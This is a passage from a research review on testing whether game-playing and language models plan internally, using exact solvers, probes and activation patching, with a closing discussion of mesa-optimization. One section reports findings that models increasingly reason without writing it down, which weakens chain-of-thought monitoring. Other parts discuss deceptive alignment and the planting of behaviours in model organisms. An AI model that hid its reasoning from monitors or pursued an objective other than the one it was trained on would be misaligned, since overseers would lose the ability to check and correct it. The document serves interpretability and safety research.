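| All discussion of the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, except paragraphs naming only first moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The text clearly affects the choice, because deleting the discussion of the chosen move matters far more than deleting the discussion of a rejected one. Restoring the paragraphs that name only first moves was enough to bring back the original choice in nearly every turn. Also restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's replies made almost no further difference.

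Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper analysis has a negligible effect. But a paragraph that names only the first move may contain a verdict the model reached by working through the replies, such as that the move looks strong. The deeper analysis would then still affect the move through that verdict, even after the researchers delete the analysis. To rule this out, they would have to remove such verdicts too.

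The second row also shows that the first two models often didn't need the discussion. With every paragraph about the chosen move removed, they still picked it in more than 60 per cent of turns. They may have used the remaining text, which still described the board and its threats, or computed the move again in their activations.

Chen and colleagues measured strength by tournament results and scored positions with h rather than an exact solver, so they can't say how often a shallow choice was a mistake. If shallow and deep analysis favoured equally good moves in most positions, ignoring the deeper lines would have weakened the models' play only slightly. A solver could settle this at least for positions late in the game. With ten empty cells there are at most about 3.6 million ways to fill the board, few enough for an ordinary program to work out the position's exact value.

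### Tic-tac-toe with every answer known

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, did have an exact answer for every position. They trained three language models on tic-tac-toe: two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. All three were released in 2024 and are tiny by current standards. A program generated all 5,478 legal positions and found the best moves in each by playing out every continuation.

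The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. Each answer earns a reward, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Here the model earned rewards for using the required format, playing a legal move and, in the main experiments, choosing a best move.

Training improved play considerably. The original models chose a best move in 0.4 to 8 per cent of positions, even when the researchers forced them to use the right format, while the trained models did so in 27 to 76 per cent. But the larger Qwen model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 per cent when the researchers showed the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in words, so its grasp of the game evidently depended on the presentation.

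Because the oracle lists every best move, Nagar and Tan could also calculate how well a random player would do. In positions with one or two legal moves, the larger Qwen model was right 83.1 per cent of the time, but random play would have scored 76 per cent. In positions with five or more legal moves, the figures were 63.6 and 39.2 per cent. They corrected for luck with

skill = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

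which gives about 30 per cent for the first group and 40 per cent for the second. The model had seemed better at the simpler positions only because they are easier to guess.

They also tested whether the model treated rotated or reflected versions of a board as equivalent. It chose matching moves only 57.7 per cent of the time on boards it hadn't seen in training, and 56.7 per cent on boards it had.

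### What the sparse features showed

Nagar and Tan looked inside the models using *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. They trained these on ordinary web text so that the features wouldn't just mirror the game. They then drew a simplified map of the activations and used the F-statistic to measure how clearly it separated different kinds of position. The F-statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, so a higher value means clearer separation.

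| Property of the position | F before training | F after training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 |
| Which boards are rotations or reflections of each other | 26 | 12 |

These figures are for layer 12 of the larger Qwen model. The stage of the game became much more prominent, while strategy and symmetry remained faint. A simplified map can distort such comparisons, so the researchers also trained probes on the raw activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 1 for whose turn it was and for the stage of the game, both before and after training. No reported score changed by more than 0.005.

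Training therefore made the model play far better without changing what the probes could decode. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model learned to rely more on facts already stated in the question and did not form new strategic concepts.

This conclusion is narrower than the contrast in their title suggests. They read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would have missed anything it worked out in the text, as they acknowledge. Unlike Jenner's team with Leela, they didn't test whether the activations contain a later move. Their results are evidence that the model lacked certain concepts at that point, but little evidence about whether it looked ahead.

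The researchers also used the exact answers for activation patching. They found 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves and copied the activations at the answer position from one run into the other. At layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 pairs. It gave that move in 10 pairs without patching, and in 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

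This result locates the choice in the last few layers but doesn't show how the model made it. A patch so close to the output could carry over a move that the model had found by search, by a heuristic or by copying it from its own written reasoning.

### When the solver does the teaching

Nagar and Tan's models learned from the oracle's answers, and the CAST method of Wang and colleagues gives a solver an even larger part in training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, on Sokoban, Rush Hour and Minesweeper. Rewarding the model only for finishing a puzzle doesn't identify which moves helped, so CAST has a solver score each one. If N(s) is the number of moves still needed from position s, a move from s to s′ earns

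credit = N(s) − N(s′).

In a Sokoban level 12 moves from a solution, a best move earns +1 and a step in the wrong direction earns −1. A push that makes the level unsolvable earns −12. CAST shrinks the largest values so that a few very bad moves don't dominate training, then adds the credit to the reward for finishing.

Across the three games, the trained model solved 62.1 per cent of puzzles at familiar difficulty levels, compared with 44.7 per cent for a model trained the same way but without the solver's credit. At harder levels, the figures were 28.4 and 18.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that CAST's training both makes the model more likely to finish the puzzle and moves its choices closer to the solver's.

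Training a model on a solver's scores rewards it for agreeing with the solver, which makes agreement weaker evidence of planning. Suppose a model that plans would match the solver in 95 per cent of some set of positions, while one that relies on learned patterns would match it in 50 per cent. A match is then 1.9 times as likely if the model plans. If training on the solver's scores raises the pattern-based model to 90 per cent, a match is only 1.06 times as likely if the model plans, and an auditor learns almost nothing from it.

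Testing a model on harder puzzles doesn't by itself show whether it plans, because harder levels are more difficult either way. The CAST model's success in Sokoban fell from 77 per cent at familiar levels to 34.8 per cent at harder ones, which might suggest that it had only learned to imitate the solver. But the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, which Wang and colleagues tested without training it themselves, also fell, from 82.5 to 51.5 per cent.

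The training raised success outside the games, from 30.2 to 37.9 per cent on simulated household tasks and from 18.8 to 22.7 per cent on simulated online shopping, averaged over models trained on each game. The models must have learned something more general than the solver's answers to particular puzzles, which could be planning or a more careful way of acting one step at a time.

### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

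Any attempt to read a model's plans from its text can miss important reasoning that the model may do elsewhere. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, warns that several properties on which monitoring depends are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

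One of the institute's tests measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate based on a broader set of tasks, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. It also finds large gains on puzzles and on tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

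Models' ability to reason without writing out their steps is likely to keep growing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability improves when initial training makes models better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design also help.

Chen and colleagues studied older models, and nobody has repeated their experiment on a model that can do this much without writing out its reasoning. Such a model might choose its move in four-in-a-row before writing a word, and a two-ply tree in its text would then be weak evidence of how far ahead it had looked. Even for the older models, the tree doesn't show how the model came up with the first moves it considered. This matters because, when a model considered only a few first moves, knowing which ones they were helped a lot to predict its choice.

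Reading the activations as well might not settle the matter, because Leela's late layers sometimes override a winning line that the network has already found. A useful first step would be to test the same model on oracle-graded positions with and without written reasoning. If its accuracy collapsed without the text, the model needed the text to choose good moves. If its accuracy held up, the model must be choosing its moves in its activations, where it could be planning or recognising patterns.

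## How would one audit a claim of planning with a tablebase?

Researchers have so far used exact answers and tests of a network's internals separately. Haque and colleagues graded Leela's moves against tablebases but didn't look inside the network. The studies that did look inside used engine-annotated Lichess puzzles. In 2026, Lin and colleagues also used Lichess puzzles to measure how well BT4 plays without search, with 20,000 positions for each length of mate from one to four moves and 5,000 for mate in five. No published study appears to have run look-ahead probes or patching on tablebase positions, although the tools already exist.

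### Turning the claim into a prediction

The claim "Leela plans in endgames" is too vague to test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that claims about a network's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A better claim might be that when Leela has only one winning move now and only one at its next turn (ply 3), its activations contain the landing square of the later move, and Leela uses that information to choose the present one. If this is right, a probe should find that later square more often from Leela's activations than from the board alone. Patching the activations at that square should also disrupt Leela's choice of first move more than patching a comparable square. Before running the tests, the auditor should decide how large both differences must be, because otherwise almost any result could count as a success.

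That claim covers look-ahead along one line. A claim of internal search also needs a prediction about alternative lines, and a tablebase could supply the positions for testing it. Jenner's team had a test that disrupts two winning attacks, but never found a way to run it on many puzzles. A program could scan a tablebase for positions with exactly two winning first moves whose continuations use different squares.

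### Positions with one right move

Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e6, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. The only winning move is to push the pawn to e7. Black's only legal reply is to move the king to f7, where it attacks the pawn. White's only winning answer is king to d7, which protects the pawn and the square where it will promote. An auditor would therefore look for information about d7 at the moment the network chooses the pawn move.

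A tablebase is better than a Lichess puzzle here because it proves that every move but the solution gives up the win. Haque and colleagues stored separate lists of the winning, drawing and losing moves in each position, so one simple query would find the positions with a single winning move.

The opponent's replies are harder to determine. When White is winning, every Black move loses, so the game value doesn't distinguish between them. Distance to mate identifies the longest defence, but several replies may tie, and the network may expect a different reply. The auditor can avoid this problem by choosing positions with only one legal reply, as in the pawn ending. Drawn positions are also useful because sometimes each side has only one move that holds the draw, in which case the tablebase determines the whole line.

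Very small endings make a weak test because a network could memorize them. King and rook against king has so few positions that a network of Leela's size could store the right move for each. Seven-piece endings have hundreds of trillions of positions, far too many to store one by one, though a network might still find the right move in many of them by applying rules.

### Pairs of positions and broken rules

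If the Black king stands on d8 instead of e8, White can no longer win. Pushing the pawn now gives check, the king steps to e8, and White must either abandon the pawn or allow a draw by stalemate. Because the two boards differ only by one square in the king's position but have different values, the auditor can use them for patching, copying the activations on d7 from the drawn board into the run on the won board.

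Jenner and colleagues chose their altered boards partly by how much Leela's output changed, so they excluded alterations that had little effect on it. With a tablebase, the auditor can choose pairs of boards by their true values and report how often the network's output reflects the difference. The auditor can also use the tablebase to find placebo pairs, in which a piece moves but the value and the winning moves stay the same. If patching from a placebo board does as much damage as patching from a real one, the damage is mostly unrelated to the later move.

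A network could solve the pawn pair by using a familiar rule instead of representing d7. Chess players know that in such endings a supported pawn usually wins if it reaches the seventh rank without giving check, and usually only draws if it gives check. The audit therefore also needs positions in which familiar rules fail.

One such rule is to promote a pawn to a queen. Suppose White has a king on f6 and a pawn on f7, and Black's king is on h7. Promoting to a queen would leave Black with no legal move but not in check, which is a draw. Promoting to a rook forces mate on White's next move. Some king moves also win, so this position doesn't belong in the set with one winning move, but it does test whether the network follows the rule.

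Jenner and colleagues dropped the easy puzzles, which left them mostly with sacrifices. An auditor could keep the easy positions and report their results separately, because a network might look ahead after a sacrifice but not in a quiet pawn ending. Cruz found that the results also depend on which moves land on the same square, so the auditor should separate those cases too.

### Probes, patching and failures

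A probe might compute the later move itself instead of reading it from the network. Jenner and colleagues' probe for the ply-3 square has about 49,000 learned parameters, and they trained it on 70 per cent of their puzzles and tested it on the rest. A random split like this is risky with a tablebase, because the tablebase contains every neighbouring position. The probe might train on a board with the Black king on a7 and then be tested on the same board with the king on a8. Training on some combinations of pieces and testing on others would be safer. The auditor should also train the same kind of probe on the plain board, on a network with random weights and on a small trained network.

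Patching needs a fair comparison square. In the pawn ending, c7 is a good choice because White's king could also go there at ply 3 but would lose the pawn. If patching c7 hurts the pawn push as much as patching d7, the network may only be using general information about the squares near its king. A tablebase lists the losing alternatives in every position, so a program can choose such squares automatically.

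The audit should include positions the network gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues found similar signs of look-ahead in forgotten and solved puzzles, so a test limited to successes can't show whether look-ahead leads to good moves. After a wrong first move, the auditor can let the network play on to see its next move. If the probe predicted that move, it may be reading a bad plan correctly, but if it predicted the tablebase's move instead, it may have detected a solution that the network overrides.

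*Playing Dumb* (2026) studies a chess transformer that imitates players of different strengths, and distinguishes what a probe can decode from what the network uses. Its experiments include retraining the output stage to test whether the network still has the knowledge needed for stronger moves when it is set to play weakly. An auditor could do the same with endgames the network misplays, but would need to repeat the retraining on a random network for comparison, since the retrained output stage can learn some chess itself.

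### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 positions, each with one winning move at ply 1 and one at ply 3. The auditor first tests how well a simple baseline can predict the ply-3 move from a few rules and the visible board, then how well a probe can predict it from the network's activations. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Positions | Number | Probe is right | Accuracy |
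|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline is right | 800 | 790 | 98.75% |
| Baseline is wrong | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The probe scores 90 per cent overall, but a probe that had only learned to copy the baseline would score 80 per cent. The 55 per cent figure is more informative because the baseline's rules can't account for those 110 correct answers.

The 55 per cent result needs several controls. A more capable probe might work out the later move from the board without help from the network. If a board-only probe gets 70 of the same 200 positions right and a probe on a random network gets 30, the probe on the trained network's activations gets 40 more right than the better control, a difference of 20 percentage points. The auditor should also work out the score from guessing, which would be about 50 per cent if each position had two equally plausible landing squares. With only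 200 positions, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 48 to 62 per cent.

The 90 misses also need checking. If the network would play a different ply-3 move in 60 of them, the probe may have correctly decoded the move the network was planning. To test whether the network uses this information, the auditor should patch the ply-3 square in the same 200 positions and check whether this harms the first move more than patching the comparison square does.

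### An early attempt in Hex

In an earlier study, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of whether a program uses what the probes detect. They studied an AlphaZero-style program on a 9×9 Hex board and chose nine patterns that Hex players recognise. In a *bridge*, for example, two stones share two empty neighbouring cells, so if the opponent takes one, the player can connect the stones through the other.

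For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards and trained probes to detect whether the pattern was present. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same random way, which kept all the information but destroyed the geometry that matters in Hex. They defined *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on the real boards minus its accuracy on the shuffled ones.

They then built 100 boards per pattern in which the program had to use the pattern or lose. If White entered a bridge, for instance, Black had to complete it immediately. The right answer in such a test is certain, as in a tablebase position with one winning move. By the end of training, the program could use all the favourable patterns to win.

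However, Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that all these tests amount to stopping the opponent from completing a chain. A program that followed only that rule might pass them all, because the tests include no positions where the rule loses. The researchers also ran no causal experiment, such as patching, so they couldn't say whether failing to recognise a pattern leads to mistakes in using it.

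Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the program avoids *dead cells*, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. At the end of training, it still played in dead cells in a quarter of the tests. Many of these moves may have been harmless, because a player who is already winning can often waste a turn and still win. A solver would show which moves changed the result, and only those should count as errors.

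With its external search, the program began to pass the tests before the probes began to improve. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search finds a pattern and the network learns it later. An audit therefore has to test the network without the search, or it may attribute the search's results to the network.

### Checking the audit on known algorithms

An auditor can't use a tablebase to check whether the audit's verdict about the network is right. That requires testing the audit on networks whose algorithms are already known. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes making such networks by compiling a program directly into a network's weights or by training a network to follow a chosen program internally.

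*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into a working transformer, so the programmer knows what each part does. But most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, which is very unlike a trained network, so a method that does well on these transformers could still fail on Leela.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow known programs. Their method starts from *interchange training*, which assigns each step of the program to a part of the network. They run the program and the network on the same two inputs and, in each, copy the result of one step from one run into the other. They then train the network to change its output exactly as the program does.

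This can leave other parts of the network influencing the answer. If the program computes 3x + 2 and the trainer assigns the calculation to one part, two unassigned parts might still do some of the calculation. Gupta and colleagues therefore also copied the unassigned parts' activations from one run to another and penalised any change in the output. They produced 86 networks this way and used 17 of them to compare five methods for finding the parts that matter. The results showed a difference between two methods that had been unclear in earlier tests on ordinary networks.

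*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends this work by labelling what each part of the InterpBench networks does, so a benchmark can grade explanations of the parts as well as their locations. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that 21 of 30 candidate programs produced trained networks that didn't reproduce the program's behaviour, and another didn't compile in time, which left eight. An auditor should therefore check that a planted algorithm works before using it as a control.

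To test an audit of planning, one would want two groups of networks that play equally well, one that searches and one that doesn't. Garrido Merchán's lookup network is a candidate for the second group, since it plays two chess endings perfectly by looking up stored distances to mate. If the audit finds look-ahead in this network, the result is a false positive.

Networks that search are harder to find. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives explicit weights for a randomised search that follows one branch of a tree to its end before trying another. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) constructs transformers that carry out several search methods, but these write out each position as they visit it, so they would be better controls for language models that reason in text than for a chess network that chooses its move in one forward pass.

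A researcher could fill this gap by using Gupta and colleagues' method on a small ending, training some networks to follow a table and others to follow a short search. Suppose an audit then detects search in 18 of 20 searching networks and 6 of 20 lookup networks (again, invented numbers). Its miss rate is 10 per cent and its false positive rate is 30 per cent, so a positive result is only three times as likely for a network that searches as for one that looks up its moves.

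These error rates might not carry over to a network that learned chess in the ordinary way. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) planted unusual behaviours in 61 small language models using seven training methods. The training method strongly affected how easily researchers' tools could identify the behaviour, and more realistic training often made it harder to identify. The differences remained after Szablewski and colleagues controlled for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. An audit that succeeds on networks with planted behaviours may therefore do worse on Leela.

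*Pando* (2026) adds a comparison that would also suit a planning audit. It trains language models to make yes-or-no decisions by following hidden decision trees over ten named facts. An investigator then predicts a model's decisions on new cases, either from examples of its behaviour alone or with tools that inspect its internals. The chess equivalent would be to test whether a probe's output predicts the network's later moves better than a record of its past play does.

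An explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trains tiny networks to compute logic gates, then counts the parts that could each produce the right output alone and the ways to interpret each part. It finds that more than one explanation can fit the same network. An auditor should therefore also try to explain the results with learned patterns instead of planning, and look for a position in which the two explanations predict different effects.

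### Oracle answers in the training data

A network's success on tablebase positions is weaker evidence of planning if the network learned from the same tables, as Leela may have. *TB Rescoring* (killrducky, 2018), a post on the project's site, describes an experiment called test30 in which Leela played its training games without a tablebase and a server then used one to correct the results. When a capture or pawn move led to a position with five or fewer pieces and no castling rights, the server gave that position's exact result to all the earlier positions it hadn't yet corrected.

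Suppose Leela reached a winning five-piece ending but then blundered into a draw. The positions before the ending would still be recorded in the training data as leading to a win. This practice continued in some form in 2021, when Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* described consulting endgame databases as the main use of the project's tool for processing training games. By then the tool also corrected the number of moves left in the game.

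The 2018 procedure used the tables to change the results that the value network learned to predict, but it didn't change the moves that the policy network learned to choose. The tables could still affect those moves indirectly, because the policy network imitates the choices of a search guided by the value network. The auditor should find out how the project processed the games for the network under test. Testing on endings with more pieces than the tables covered would help, but only partly, because the server also passed results back to earlier positions with more pieces. The cleanest option is to train a new network on uncorrected games.

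Contamination mainly weakens good play as evidence of planning. If patching shows that a network relies on information about its next move, that finding is valid wherever the training labels came from, though the network might still be using a learned pattern rather than planning.

### Positions that never come up

A tablebase contains every legal position with a given set of pieces, and most look nothing like the end of a real game. Leela's error rate was highest in uncommon kinds of position, and a random sample would contain many of these. If the audit found no look-ahead in such a sample, the network might still look ahead in more common positions. The auditor could instead take endgame positions from the network's own games, use the tablebase to find those with only one right move, and report results on a random sample separately.

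Even then, the result would apply only to positions with few pieces. The clearest evidence of look-ahead in Leela comes from sacrifices on crowded boards, which no tablebase covers, so a negative result in quiet endings wouldn't refute that evidence. Connect Four avoids this limitation because its oracle covers the whole game. An auditor could train a Connect Four network by self-play, without oracle labels, and run the same tests from the opening to the last disc.

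## What do results in solved games say about mesa-optimization in open-ended systems?

Even if an audit established that a Connect Four network compares several lines before each move, most of the worry about mesa-optimizers would remain unresolved. That worry combines four claims about a system operating in the world: it searches through possible plans, it represents an objective and uses it to choose among them, that objective differs from the one its training rewarded, and it still pursues that objective competently in situations its training never covered.

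A system can search without having a wrong objective, and searching isn't necessary for pursuing one. A program that runs A* on a Sokoban level searches for a way to reach an objective it represents, but nobody considers it dangerous. An agent that has learned to head for red things instead of doors pursues the wrong objective even in new mazes, but a simple rule for approaching red things could produce this behaviour without search.

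Games have provided the best evidence on search. Leela represents later moves along at least one line, and alternative routes compete within the Sokoban network. Games have provided much less evidence on objectives. Jenner has pointed out that Leela could search in a chess-specific way without explicitly representing the aim of winning.

The closest result on whether the network's objective differs from the training objective comes from the routes that Taufeeque and colleagues drew into the Sokoban network's memory. Their conference slides list the training rewards as 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, with deductions of 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. When the researchers drew two routes, the network kept the one that was six squares longer, which would lose about 0.6 points. Its rule for choosing routes therefore isn't the one that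 training rewarded, although the difference is harmless and appeared in a situation that the researchers set up by hand.

Researchers have also tested game networks in unfamiliar settings, such as Sokoban levels with extra boxes and chess boards with fifteen knights. These tests measured whether the networks could still play well. They couldn't show that a network was skilfully pursuing a different goal, because nobody had specified what that goal might be.

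### Reasons to expect some transfer

The Sokoban network proves that ordinary training can produce a planner, and Leela's forgotten puzzles prove that a network can favour a winning move in its middle layers without playing it. These examples are enough to refute the claim that such things can't happen, but we can't infer from them how common either is in other systems.

Games are also a good place to find out how often a method is wrong. The stated aim of the Sokoban research is to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. Researchers can test a method for this on game-playing networks whose workings people already understand, which takes little computing power or labor. The Sokoban network has about a hundredth as many parameters as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Jenner spent three or four months full-time on the chess study and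 had no earlier experience interpreting networks.

Failures in these trials are more informative than successes, because a method that passes may still fail on a larger and messier network. If a method detects search in Garrido Merchán's lookup network, that result is enough to show the method is unsound, without testing it on a large language model.

Some techniques may be useful outside games. In a post about his team's study, Jenner recommends using a weaker model to choose the test cases, as the team did with its puzzles. A researcher studying a language model could drop the questions that a much smaller model also answers correctly. Any planning would probably matter in the remaining questions, where the larger model does better.

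### What a game leaves out

In chess and Sokoban the rules never change, so training can build them into the weights. The Sokoban network's kernels, for example, stop routes at walls because walls always block boxes. An agent that runs a business or writes software has to work out what its actions will do, and sometimes it will be wrong. A network's ability to plan with built-in rules is therefore only weak evidence that it could plan with rules it has just learned.

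The board also contains almost everything the player needs to know. Real situations are only partly visible and have no complete list of legal moves, so the task is harder and there is no oracle, because no program could compute the value of every action.

A more serious difference is that winning is what Leela's developers want, what its training rewards, and what an auditor grades it on. A network that pursued the training reward would play the same moves in every position as one that pursued its developers' intentions. For most other systems, developers can reward only an imperfect proxy for what they want.

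Finally, a chess position contains no information about the people who train or test the network. Deceptive alignment requires a system that models its own training, which a network whose only input is the board position cannot do. Finding no deception in Leela is therefore no evidence about whether systems that read and write about their own training are deceptive.

Jenner judged the chess results "only mildly useful for AI safety", a view the study's co-authors may not share. Only about a tenth of Jenner's motivation for the project was to find out whether learned search occurs naturally, and about another tenth was to get a simple real example to study. The usual reasons for worrying about learned search apply to search with a compact, explicit objective that could be swapped for another. Jenner hadn't expected to find this kind of search in Leela and thinks it quite unlikely to be there.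 Jenner had also assumed that finding evidence of search would involve understanding the network, but the evidence of look-ahead was surprisingly easy to find and the algorithm behind it remained mostly unknown.

Taufeeque and colleagues, by contrast, call their Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer. The two judgements are compatible. Taufeeque and colleagues have good evidence that their network searches, while Jenner's doubts are about the objective, which is also the weakest part of the case for calling the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer.

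### Is search a separate thing to find?

Researchers look for search inside networks partly because they hope to find the goal that guides it, and perhaps to replace that goal with a better one. This would be easiest if search were a separate component of the network. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training may produce search because it tends to favour simple solutions, and a procedure for finding good moves can be much shorter to describe than a list of the right move for every situation.

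*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post, replies that training doesn't reward short descriptions. Training looks for the parameters that work best with a fixed amount of computation per output. A search uses some of that computation on candidates it then discards, so a collection of heuristics might do better with the same amount. The post allows an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as finding a way through randomised mazes.

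The game results fit this exception better than they fit the post's title. Sokoban layouts vary from level to level, one wrong push can make any of them unsolvable, and training produced a network that forms competing plans. The tree task that Brinkmann and colleagues studied has a shortcut, which is to work backward from the goal, and the network learned it. Leela seems to combine some look-ahead with a large store of learned patterns.

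A network's design also affects how easily it can learn to search. NicholasKees and janus note that information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a search had to score positions at several stages, the network would need to learn the scoring again in each layer involved. The Sokoban network avoids this by applying the same kernels repeatedly, so the clearest case of learned planning comes from a design that can repeat a step without learning it again. Leela does not reuse its weights this way. For language models, the limit applies only within a single forward pass, because a model that writes out its reasoning runs the same layers again for every token.

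*Searching for Searching for Search* doubts that the whole project is worthwhile. It tries to define search broadly enough to cover every plausible case, but calls the resulting definition useless because it gives no guidance on what to look for in a network. A narrow definition would miss any network whose method people hadn't thought of. The post suggests looking for smaller steps instead, such as generating, evaluating and comparing options, and eliminating some.

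The Sokoban research fits this advice fairly well. Some kernels generate routes, negative values at walls eliminate those that hit walls, and competition between directions selects one. The evidence is weakest for evaluation. Researchers can agree on all this and still disagree about whether to call the process search.

The same post warns that finding a search may not reveal a goal, and the Sokoban network is an example. According to the researchers, one route survives because it connected first. Nobody would call connecting routes quickly the network's goal, and replacing that rule would not give the network a new goal.

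Part of the dispute is about what "search" means. The post on gradient descent uses the word for evaluating several candidates and returning the best one. The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses it for a general problem-solving procedure, which can take any of a wide range of problems and return a solution. The Sokoban network roughly fits the first definition, but no game network in these studies fits the second, because nobody has found a way to give one a different objective and have it plan for that. A commenter on the post who defends the second definition argues that the case for mesa-optimizers depends on it. If so, the game results concern a much narrower ability than the one people worry about.

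The two meanings also apply differently to ordinary mathematics. *Gauss–Jordan elimination* solves a set of equations exactly by adding and subtracting them until the answer appears, without trying any candidates. It would be odd to call this a search under the first meaning, even though it finds the best answer every time.

### Optimization inside a forward pass

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) use the term "mesa-optimization" for something that sounds quite different. A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its parameters, which is called *in-context learning*. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, they propose that transformers do this by running an optimization algorithm as they process the input.

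They trained transformers to continue sequences of numbers. In the simplest task, a hidden linear rule turns each item into the next, and the rule changes from sequence to sequence. The network has to infer the rule from the items it has seen. The standard way to do this is *least squares*, which chooses the rule Φ that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

L(Φ) = ½ · sum over t of ‖s_{t+1} − Φ s_t‖².

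Here s_t is item t of the sequence. Least squares gives the exact answer in a short calculation, so it can serve as the oracle, as a tablebase does in chess.

A rule can predict the next item in the sequence 1, 2, 4 by multiplying the latest item by some number φ. Least squares gives φ = (1·2 + 2·4) / (1² + 2²) = 2 and predicts 8. *Gradient descent* starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error. From φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives φ = 1 and a prediction of 4, and the second gives φ = 1.5 and a prediction of 6. An observer could tell the methods apart from these predictions alone, because each makes a characteristic error.

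Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single simplified attention layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent. When they trained such a layer, its weights and outputs closely matched this construction. Networks with several layers performed like a more elaborate algorithm run for one step per layer, which also transforms the data so that each step makes more progress. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict as well as possible without fitting it to the networks, so the match was a real prediction. Probes could also read the next item more accurately from later layers, as expected if the estimate improves step by step. A six-layer network came close to the least-squares answer but did not reach it.

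The evidence is very good for the single layer because the weights themselves match the theory. For deeper networks, it relies more on performance, and different methods can be equally accurate. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports a small trained transformer that fits straight lines about as accurately as four steps of gradient descent. It has only two layers, while a known construction needs three layers for just two steps. An earlier version, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), sets the weights of such a network by hand so that it calculates the least-squares answer directly, much as elimination does. The trained networks didn't all follow this construction either.

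### What the exact solution exposed

Least squares works for inputs of any kind, so researchers can check whether a network has learned it by testing the network on unfamiliar kinds of input. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained transformers on inputs of 20 numbers each, all from a ten-dimensional part of the 20-dimensional space. When they tested the transformers on inputs from the remaining ten dimensions, the transformers' errors rose sharply, while least squares did as well as before. Even on familiar inputs, the error of least squares was several orders of magnitude lower than the transformers' once there were enough examples to determine the rule.

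Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, found a similar weakness. When they made the target numbers ten times larger, a trained transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 100 million. If its errors had grown in proportion to the numbers, the factor would have been 100. Adding layers improved accuracy at first, as extra steps of gradient descent would, but the improvement nearly stopped between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent eventually reaches an error almost a million times smaller.

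These results don't overturn the finding about the single layer, because Hill's and Liu's teams studied standard transformers. They also don't rule out that a standard transformer approximates gradient descent on the kind of data it was trained on. Liu and colleagues proved that one layer of ordinary attention can't multiply two numbers exactly for every input, so even a network that had learned the right steps would carry them out imprecisely. But an approximation that fails this badly on new inputs isn't a general algorithm. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) likewise concludes from Hill and colleagues' work that good performance on such tasks doesn't prove that a network has learned a general procedure.

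Failures are easier to interpret in the regression studies than in chess. A chess network that errs on a strange board might still be searching, but misjudging the positions where its search stops. The least squares formula applies equally to every input, so a failure is direct evidence against the claim that the network computes it.

This has little bearing on the dangers that Hubinger and colleagues described. Von Oswald and colleagues propose that the internal objective is to predict the sequence accurately, which is also what training rewards. The process lasts for one input and affects nothing outside it. According to the post on gradient descent, a few steps of this kind are also barely a search, because most of the work is in setting up the starting point and the error measure.

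Engineers can also build an optimizer into a network on purpose. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built a layer that solves a least-squares problem at every position in the text, using an explicit solver that can take more steps on harder inputs. They trained language models of up to a billion parameters with it. The code specifies both this optimizer and what it minimises, so nobody has to probe the models to find out.

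### Solving one game under two objectives

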